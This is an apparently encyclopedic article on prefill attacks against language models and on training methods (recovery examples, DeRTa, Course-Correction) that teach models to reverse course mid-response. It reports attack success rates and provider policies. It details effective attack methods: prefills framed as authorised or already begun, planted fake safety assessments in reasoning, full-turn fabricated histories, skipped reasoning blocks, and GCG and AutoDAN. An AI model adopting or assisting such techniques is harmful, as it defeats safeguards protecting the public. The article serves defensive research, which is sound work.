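# Robustness of trained course reversal to prefilling and adaptive attacks

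## How prefilling works and what it means for a model to change course

Developers of large language models train them to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can get around this training by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's response, typically an opening that agrees to help, and having the model continue from there. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to reverse course, which means switching to safe text partway through a response that has turned harmful. Whether a model still does this under attack depends on how much of the response the attacker can write, and on whether the attacker knows about the training and has built the attack to defeat it.

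### How a chat model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This loop handles all earlier tokens the same way, whether the model generated them or a person typed them.

Chat works the same way. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that the software turns a conversation into one long token sequence, using a layout called the chat template, in which control tokens mark who is speaking. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, a model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it. The markers differ from model to model, even between two chat models built on the same base.

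The marker that opens the assistant's turn also matters for safety. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted it again in the middle of harmful responses and found that well-aligned models then usually refused. A linear classifier that read the model's internal state at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from benign conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier did markedly worse at the last ordinary token of the response. So the model still has information that a response is harmful well after the opening, even when ordinary generation continues that response.

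Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained its R1-Zero model with a template that puts the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags, and rewarded it only for following this format and for correct final answers. The training included no examples of how to reason, yet as it went on, the model increasingly stopped partway through a problem to recheck earlier steps, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Some capacity to change course can therefore emerge without direct training, at least in mathematics.

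### What a prefill does

Write $x$ for the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the response. A model $\pi$ normally generates the whole response, with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In a prefill of length $k$, someone else fixes the first $k$ tokens of the response, $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The model samples token $k+1$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$, where $x$ is the request, and continues as usual. The weights and the request stay the same, but the model no longer samples the first $k$ tokens, so safety training can no longer work by influencing them.

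Most prefills are harmless. The example in the Hugging Face guide starts the response with the opening characters of a record in JSON, a standard data format, so that the model completes the record instead of discussing it.

An example with invented numbers shows why forcing an agreeable opening weakens a refusal. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant not to reveal the endings of detective novels. When a customer asks who the murderer is, the assistant starts its reply with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time. It always declines after "Sorry", but only 5% of the time after "Sure", because in nearly all its training text agreement is followed by help. Overall, it keeps the secret in 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.05, or 98.1%, of conversations. If the customer writes "Sure" at the start of the assistant's reply, the refusal rate drops to 5%, although none of the model's probabilities have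 changed. Ordinary testing would have rated this assistant highly because it rarely starts with "Sure" on its own.

An attacker can also write into the chain of thought. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted partial reasoning for a model to continue. In one experiment they used the first 200 words a less safe model had written about the same request, and most of the models tested then gave unsafe answers more often. The self-checking that emerges in mathematics evidently does not guarantee that a model will check reasoning inserted by an attacker.

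How a model can respond to a prefill depends on where the attacker puts it. With the templates that Hugging Face describes, prefilling the visible answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot reason before answering. Prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open, so the model can still write reasoning that contradicts the attacker's text.

### Shallow alignment

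The standard explanation for why prefilling works comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They called a model's alignment shallow if safety training had changed the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the response, just enough to produce a refusal. (The base model is the model before that training.)

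To test for this they compared aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, one token position at a time. They took the 330 harmful instructions of a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$ in those answers they computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token $v$:

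$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The divergence is zero where the two models make the same predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. For both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's.

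A second experiment showed that a few prefilled words can make a model look safe even if it has had no safety training. Without a prefill, the base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the base Gemma model to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues prefilled a short apology and the start of a refusal, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, because the models continued the refusal in the usual way. Safety training can take the same shortcut by raising the probability of a few stock refusal openings. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark with one of two such phrases.

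A model that relies on this shortcut should fail under prefilling. In the paper's extreme case, training pushes the probability of the first harmful token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The whole harmful response then has probability zero, so the model looks perfectly safe until someone supplies the first token. Real models came close enough to this for the attack to work. Llama-2-7B-Chat went from almost no harmful answers to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens and 51.5% with ten, then leveled off, reaching 57.0% with forty. Only responses with the most harmful grade on a five-point scale counted as successes, so the remaining 43% were not necessarily all refusals.

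Qi and colleagues pointed to the training data to explain why safety training mostly changes how responses begin. People who write example responses do not naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for its own responses, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful ones that training could correct.

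Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, describe a mechanism that would make safety training shallow even when it uses complete refusals. They measured the probability that two base Llama models gave to each successive token of prewritten refusals and harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and then stayed high. A base model can thus finish a refusal by itself once it has the opening. The model learns very little from a token it already predicts confidently. If the token's probability exceeds $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the prediction, which determines how far training moves the weights, is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Learning therefore concentrates on the opening. The proof assumes probabilities close to one, while Lyu and colleagues consider values around 0.5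 already high for open-ended text, and they present their measurements as support for a weaker version of the claim.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also identifies weak gradients at late positions as the cause, but attributes them to position itself, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive more of the training signal. The difference matters for training course reversal. If Lyu and colleagues are right, the model can still learn a lot from a late token when the base model assigns it a low probability, and a refusal that follows harmful text is very improbable. The results of Qi and colleagues fit this explanation better. Fine-tuning on a set built from only 256 harmful requests, with refusals that begin after harmful text, clearly raised the divergence at later positions.

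Shallow alignment persists in models newer than those in which Qi and colleagues found it. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% in a range of open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) still treat shallow alignment as normal for aligned models, and try to exploit it by training the model to write an explicit decision to comply or refuse in the influential first positions of its response. Reasoning-based safety training can reach further into the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies the same token-by-token measure, KL divergence, after such training and finds that it stays high throughout responses to safety-related requests. But KL divergence only shows that predictions have changed, and a model could move far from its base without becoming harder to attack.

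### Three ways to change course

The simplest course reversal is a refusal that begins partway through a response. The model refuses and ends the response, but the harmful text already in it stays there. Developers can teach this with recovery examples, which are responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

A model can also emit a special token that retracts what came before. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses a reset token. The provider's software discards everything up to and including the token, and the user receives only the response that follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement. A backtrack token marks only a recent stretch of text for removal or replacement.

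A reasoning model can reverse course before it starts its answer. It begins its chain of thought by working towards helping with a harmful request, then rejects that approach later in its reasoning and answers accordingly. Peng and colleagues train for this by starting the model from flawed reasoning and rewarding it only if the final answer is good.

### What the attacker can reach

An ordinary API user sends requests to a provider's servers and gets text back. Some providers also let users prefill the response or adjust the probabilities of particular tokens.

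A better-informed attacker knows the model's weights but still has to attack through the provider's API. Zhang and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker when they tested their reset token. The attacker also knew how the defence worked but, because the token was privileged, could neither type it into a prompt nor lower its probability. This is realistic because some companies publish a model's weights and presumably run a version of the same model in their own products.

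Someone who runs open weights on their own computer has no such limits. They control the template, sampling and display, so they can prefill the answer or the reasoning, ban a reset token, or read the text it was supposed to discard. They can also fine-tune the safety training away. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with only 100 harmful examples and six update steps. A reset token can therefore protect a model only when a provider operates it.

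An attacker who knows the weights can use two standard attacks even without prefill access. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix to a harmful request that makes a chosen agreeable opening as likely as possible, so that the model writes the opening itself. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreak prompts and uses a language model to vary them, keeping changes that make the chosen harmful response more likely. Its prompts read like ordinary prose, which helps them get past filters that look for improbable text.

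### How researchers score the outcome

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response that a judge considers harmful. A safety score is the share of responses that the judge considers safe. Studies of reset tokens also report a reset rate, the share of generations in which the model emits the token. This rate doesn't measure whether the replacement text is safe, so it needs to be reported with an ASR.

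The judge is nearly always another program. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as harmful. To test the reset token, Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the safety of only the final response, not the chain of thought, so a model that reasons through something dangerous and then declines counts as safe. To detect refusals, the prefill tests in *Any-Depth Alignment* searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases instead of using a judge model. This method misses refusals that are worded unusually or come later.

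These choices can change a result considerably. Ma and colleagues found that automatic judges disagreed on a substantial fraction of individual responses, although their own method came out ahead overall under all six judges they tried. Comparing a trained model with its untrained counterpart, on the same requests and under the same judge, is therefore much more reliable than comparing percentages from different papers.

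## Who can prefill a model: commercial APIs and open weights

An attacker can prefill a model through a commercial API only if the provider lets callers write the start of the model's response. Several providers allow this, though Anthropic removed the feature from its newer models in 2026. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can always prefill them.

### Anthropic's removal of prefilling

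In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still recommended prefilling to its customers. A request to its API contains a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Developers could end the list with an unfinished assistant message, and Claude would continue it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* suggested using this to skip introductory remarks, force output into formats such as JSON, and keep Claude in character during role-play. In October 2025 Anthropic noted that prefilling could not be combined with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude writes a chain of thought before its answer.

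Anthropic stopped allowing prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That model's *System Card* (2026) announced that developers could no longer write the start of a response for it to continue. A request that tries to do so now gets a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* applied this rule to all models from Claude 4.6 onwards, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms it for the company's newest models.

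Buying access through a cloud company does not seem to get around the rule. The migration guide also covers Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. It makes an exception for Bedrock on an older tool for operating computers, but none for prefilling. Agno, a company whose software connects applications to models, reports in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that its software now adds a user message to the end of any conversation that would otherwise trigger the error, whichever of these services supplies the model.

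Anthropic's main explanation for removing prefilling, given in its prompting guide, is that its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of it unnecessary. In the system card, Anthropic called prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but did not explicitly give this as the reason for removing it.

The guide also suggests replacements for legitimate uses of prefilling. Developers who need JSON can have the API enforce a format, and those who want to resume an interrupted response can quote it in a user message. Some developers had been prefilling to get past unnecessary refusals, which is the same technique attackers use. Anthropic says Claude now judges better when to refuse, so a clear prompt should be enough for these developers.

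Models older than Claude 4.6 still accept prefills, and Anthropic counted one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, among its current models in November 2026. Callers can also still write complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation. An attacker can use this to invent a history in which Claude has already helped with something harmful, then ask it to continue. Anthropic calls this a full-turn prefill attack and reported that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to it, though less so than other models.

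A full-turn attack gives the attacker less control than an ordinary prefill, because the model writes its new response from the first token, where shallow safety training has the most effect.

### Other providers

DeepSeek gives callers more control than Anthropic ever did. *Chat Completions API*, the reference for DeepSeek's current models, describes a beta option that forces the model to begin its answer with the caller's text. A second beta field lets the caller supply the chain of thought before that answer. An attacker can therefore plant reasoning in a DeepSeek model without running the model themselves. DeepSeek can still filter the output, since the reference includes a status code for responses that its content filter has removed.

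The French developer Mistral AI has a similar option for prefilling answers. Its *Prefix Use Cases* shows how to use the option to keep a model replying in French, and lists preventing jailbreaks as another use. This defense can work because, as Qi and colleagues found, a model will usually continue a refusal that someone else has begun.

Companies that host other developers' open models set their own rules on prefilling. Huawei Cloud documents it for models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gives the example of completing a half-written program. SiliconFlow offers it as *前缀续写* ("prefix continuation") for models that don't reason and for the Qwen3 family with reasoning switched off, but not for DeepSeek-R1.

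The evidence for OpenAI and Google is older and comes from outside the companies. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not supported prefilling through its API in any model after GPT-3.5 Turbo, while two of Google's Gemini 2.0 models accepted prefills. Both companies have released several generations of models since.

| Provider and models | Answer prefill | Reasoning prefill | Date of information |
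|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | No | No | December 2026 |
| Anthropic, earlier models | Yes | No | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro and Flash | Yes, in beta | Yes, in beta | November 2026 |
| Huawei Cloud, hosted open models | Yes | Unknown | August 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Unknown | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, after GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | Unknown | Early 2025, from Li and colleagues |
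| Google, Gemini 2.0 | Yes | Unknown | Early 2025, from Li and colleagues |

### Anthropic's check on returned reasoning

Anthropic has also restricted what callers can do with reasoning that Claude has already written. Its API returns this reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks, which the caller sends back with each new message in a longer conversation so that Claude can build on its earlier thoughts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a new check on these blocks was introduced with the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The API now verifies that everything before a returned block, including earlier messages, the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools, is unchanged since Claude wrote the block. If something has changed, the request fails unless the caller has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped.

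At first the check was binding only for accounts created from August 31, 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that the purpose is to hinder distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Encryption alone did not prevent this, because a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its own reasoning and print it.

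Anthropic does not present the check as a defence against prefill attacks, and the check probably does little to stop full-turn ones. An attacker who invents a conversation can leave out the thinking blocks, so the API has nothing to compare. The company's technical documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, tells developers who remove a password or other sensitive text from a history to remove every later thinking block too. Claude then continues without that reasoning.

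Enforcement has also depended on where the request comes from. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, reported in its *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* that edits that would fail on Anthropic's own API succeeded through OpenRouter.

### What prefill access adds to an attack

Experiments by Li and colleagues give some idea of what an attacker loses when a provider removes prefilling. They sent the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark to six commercial models. In one attack, they prefilled every response with the same type of agreeable opening. In the other, a second language model repeatedly read the target's response and rewrote the opening until a judge model classified the attack as successful or the attempts ran out. As a control, they left the response empty and used the user's message to instruct the model to begin with a certain phrase.

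| Model | Opening requested in the prompt | Fixed prefill | Optimised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.6% | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.2% | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% | 12.1% | 22.7% |

The figures are attack success rates (ASRs), as the judge model scored them. Asking the model for an agreeable opening almost never worked, because it was free to refuse. Prefilling the opening raised the ASR on DeepSeek V3 about a hundredfold. The optimised attack had several attempts at each request, so part of its advantage over the fixed prefill comes from the extra attempts.

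The low figures for the two Claude models are hard to interpret because, under the optimised attack, their responses often broke off after a few words. Li and colleagues suspected that a separate filter was cutting the responses off. If so, the results are weak evidence about whether Claude itself would have changed course.

Prefilling mattered more for Claude when combined with another attack. ReNeLLM, which needs no prefill access, rewrites a harmful request and embeds it in an innocuous-looking scenario. Alone, it succeeded on 63.7% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37.7% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an optimised prefill raised these rates to 85.8% and 76.9%.

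Removing the feature would have helped a provider by undoing those increases. It would have left the original 63.7% and 37.7% unchanged, because it doesn't change how the model behaves once a harmful response has begun. An attacker can exploit the same shallow alignment without prefilling by getting the model to write the agreeable opening itself, as GCG does. A provider that tests a model only through an API that rejects prefills may not discover how the model would continue harmful text.

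### Prefilling open weights

A developer cannot withdraw prefilling from a model whose weights are public, because the user's own software builds the token sequence. Prefilling then takes only a little code. OpenAI's API models did not allow prefilling when Li and colleagues did their study, but OpenAI later published the weights of gpt-oss, and anyone who downloads them can prefill that model. The user can also run the model without the filters that a provider would apply to requests and responses, leaving only the safeguards trained into it.

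*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, is the largest study of how well those safeguards hold. They tested 50 open models from six developers on 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They devised 23 prefill strategies with five versions of each, giving 115 prefills per request. They generated most of the prefills with an openly available model whose refusals had been removed, so the attack required little manual work.

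Two judge models then scored each response without seeing the prefill. The first rated how much the response would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the second labelled it harmful or not. Struppek and colleagues counted a response as a success only if the first judge gave it at least a 4 and the second labelled it harmful. This makes their figures more conservative than those of studies that rely on one judge.

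They reported two versions of the ASR. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five versions of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For a set $R$ of requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} S(r,a), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \max_{a} S(r,a).$$

The first describes an attacker who uses the same strategy for every request, and the second describes one who tries all 23 strategies on each request. Both assume the attacker can recognise a useful answer among the failures.

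A model that is asked 115 times may give a harmful answer by luck, so Struppek and colleagues also sent every request 115 times without a prefill and scored the responses in the same way. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests without a prefill, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Most of the other large recent models resisted plain requests better, and Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most often.

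With prefills, nearly all of these differences disappeared. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. All strategies together succeeded on close to 100% of requests to these models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant. No general strategy succeeded on more than about a third of requests to it, though together they succeeded on 75%. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were less safe.

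The wording of the prefill made a large difference. A generic promise to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over six large models, and naming the subject of the request raised this to 47.1%. The three best strategies, which made the harmful answer look authorised, well sourced or already begun, averaged between 67% and 74%. A developer who tests course reversal only with generic promises to help will therefore overestimate how safe the model is.

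### Reasoning models in the FAR.AI study

For most reasoning models, the near-100% figures include many responses in which the model did change course. When Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful content in their reasoning but often refused in the final answer. The study counted these cases as successes because the reasoning already contained organised, detailed instructions. That is the right choice for open weights, where the attacker can read everything the model writes. Peng and colleagues scored only the final answer, and their rule would have counted many of the same responses as safe.

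OpenAI's gpt-oss behaved differently. When attackers prefilled its reasoning, the larger version usually noted briefly that the request was not allowed and then refused, which kept the combined success rate of all strategies to 25%. But when they inserted an empty reasoning block and prefilled the answer directly, the combined rate rose to at least 99% for both sizes. The model's resistance evidently depended on the reasoning step, which a user with the weights can skip.

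Callers cannot turn off reasoning in recent Claude models through the API. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that tries to do so returns an error for that model, as it does for Fable 5.1. Reasoning is also hard to skip in some open models. When Struppek and colleagues inserted the token that ends the reasoning, newer Qwen3 models mostly reasoned anyway.

Skipping the reasoning made gpt-oss less capable as well as less safe. The larger version normally scores 96.2% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but its accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with nearly all strategies. An attacker who needs hard technical reasoning would get worse answers this way, though one who only wants facts the model has memorised might not.

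A prefill tailored to the model avoided most of that loss. Struppek and colleagues observed that gpt-oss usually starts its responses to borderline requests outside the test set with a short safety assessment. They wrote a reasoning prefill that imitated such an assessment but with the opposite conclusion. With little refinement, it succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the score on the mathematics problems by only 4.8 points. A similar prefill for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next succeeded on 54.8% of requests, or 83.8% when they also ended the reasoning early. Both models seem to treat a planted safety judgement much as they would their own, so checking for safety does not protect them if the attacker can write the result of the check.

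People with access to the weights can alter the model so that it no longer refuses, instead of prefilling its answers. Struppek and colleagues compared the two methods on three models, using versions that others had already altered to remove refusals. Without any prefill, these versions gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of the requests, roughly matching the combined prefill strategies. For gpt-oss, a judge model rated the answers obtained by prefilling as better in 86.9% of comparisons. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it favored the altered versions' answers by a similar or larger margin. Better resistance to prefilling would make misuse less convenient, but it would not stop a determined user of open weights.

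The requests in the study were mostly general questions that need little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct, so the success rates could overestimate the danger. Struppek and colleagues tested no defences and left repeated prefilling for future work. In that attack, the user inserts another prefill each time the model refuses, which would directly target a model trained to change course.

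## Training refusals that begin partway through a response

If a model continues harmful text because its training never showed it stopping, an obvious remedy is to train it on responses that do stop. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., April 2024), a survey of open problems, suggested fine-tuning models on conversations in which the assistant first agrees to help, then backs out and refuses. By the end of July, three groups had tried versions of the idea on models that are now several generations old.

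### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues started with triplets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. Ordinary safety training makes $r$ more likely directly after $x$. A recovery example inserts the first $k$ tokens of $h$ between $x$ and $r$, and the model learns to produce $r$ after them. For the bookshop assistant that must keep the endings of detective novels secret, a recovery example might read, "The murderer turns out to be the I'm sorry, but I can't reveal the ending." The refusal interrupts the sentence without a transition, so Qi and colleagues had to construct such examples.

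The training examples used 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the tests. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy of that model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests generated the harmful responses.

The length of the harmful opening, $k$ tokens, varied at random. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. On average, 30% of the training examples therefore had openings of more than 40 tokens, the longest prefill in the later tests.

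The training minimised

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r) \sim D_H,\, k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha) \, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y') \sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term is small when the model $\pi_\theta$ gives the refusal a high probability after the harmful opening. The opening appears only as context, so the training does not make the model more likely to write it. The second term discourages the model from changing its behaviour on ordinary requests, using a set $D_B$ of harmless instructions paired with the responses that the model gave before the training. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and made ten passes through the 256 triplets in batches of 16, for a total of only 160 updates.

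They then compared the model's ASR before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

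In the last of these attacks, the attacker samples a response under many different settings and keeps the most harmful one.

A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the test prefills, so the model had not simply learned to recognise the style of the Llama copy that generated its training data. Helpfulness fell slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

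GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. For this attack, Qi and colleagues searched for a new suffix against the trained model and reported the best three of ten runs, so the figures reflect a fairly persistent attacker. They also warned that attacks designed specifically against the method might defeat it. Because they had no access to Llama-2's original safety training, they could only add recovery examples to a finished model, which they considered worse than including them from the start.

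### DeRTa's refusal target at every position

Each recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to refusal, which Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, thought was too little training. They had found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never refused late. In 800 test queries across six kinds of attack, a refusal word appeared within the first five tokens of 478 responses and later in only two.

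Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big].$$

The first is a recovery example in which the harmful response can be cut off at any point. The second trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next word at every position in the harmful response, so a 300-token response gives the model 300 chances to learn to switch to a refusal. As in Qi and colleagues' method, neither trains the model to produce the harmful tokens.

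Yuan and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 and Mistral models without prior instruction training, using 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. They did not test harmful prefills of increasing length. Their nearest equivalent, CompletingAttack, removes all the chat markers and rewrites the request as the beginning of a text, which the model continues much as a base model would. They also used CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task so that the harmful content emerges only after the model has written part of the code. People judged whether the responses were harmful.

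Testing the two losses separately on Llama-3-70B gave these ASRs:

| Training | CompletingAttack | CodeAttack | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.0% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| With harmful openings | 25.0% | 88.0% | 36.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% | 2.0% |

Training on harmful openings alone helped a lot against CompletingAttack but not at all against CodeAttack. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to CodeAttack's unfamiliar format. CompletingAttack still succeeded 25.0% of the time against their version of Qi and colleagues' method. Most of DeRTa's advantage therefore comes from the second loss.

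Another test used a prefill aimed at the defence itself. The prefill began with an apology, so that the model's most common refusal word had already appeared, and then offered to answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request, but the test used a single fixed template, and an attacker could try others.

DeRTa made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions. On XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions with alarming wording, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate across the six attacks from 8.8% to 13.2%. The test used the remaining XSTest questions, so the fix might work less well on other kinds of harmless questions.

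### Course-Correction's ranked responses

Recovery examples and DeRTa both train a model to imitate a refusal. In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on comparisons between responses, to teach it to prefer an early reversal to a late one.

The researchers started with 50,000 harmful requests, each with a complete harmful response. They cut each response at punctuation marks roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. At each cut, they added a short phrase signalling a change of mind and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the rest, which produced four corrected versions. Human reviewers checked 200 of these corrections and accepted 98%. Each request then had six ranked responses, with a fully safe one at the top and the uncorrected harmful one at the bottom. These form 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 in total.

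Xu and colleagues used a standard algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. In ten of the 15 pairs, both responses begin with the same harmful text. The probability of that shared text appears in both fractions and cancels out. All the training pressure then falls on what happens after the two responses diverge, where one turns back and the other carries on.

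The C2-Eval test is itself a prefill attack. It gives the model the first 10, 20, and so on up to 80 tokens of a harmful response, samples 20 continuations of at most 32 tokens, and uses GPT-4o to count how many change course. The average share that did so across the eight lengths rose from 61.6% to 83.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 85.5% to 86.9% for Qwen2-7B.

The scoring differs too much to rank these figures against those of Qi and colleagues, which look better even though they trained the same Llama model on far less data. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it had not changed course within 32 tokens, and noticed that some models add a warning only after finishing the harmful part. Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the worst possible harmfulness grade as failures.

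The gains against jailbreak prompts were uneven. GCG's success rate on the Llama model fell from 71.0% to 38.6%, but AutoDAN's fell only from 54% to 52%. On Qwen2-7B, AutoDAN still succeeded 97% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also ran C2-Eval on ten models as their developers had released them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest, changing course in 96.3% of continuations. Qwen2-72B did so in only 18.2%, although Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, reached 85.5%. A high score on C2-Eval does not guarantee robustness to other prefills. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, a prefill attack succeeded on 90.1% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly later version of the top scorer, though that test used different requests, prefills and scoring.

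### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

None of the three groups tested a harmful prefill longer than 80 tokens, but Zhang and colleagues tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Well-aligned models rarely write long harmful responses, so they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to produce a GPT model that complied with every harmful request. They made the prefills by cutting off this model's responses, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, at different points.

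They tested the original Gemma-2-9B and a version trained with Qi and colleagues' method. With 500 tokens prefilled, the two refused this often:

| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
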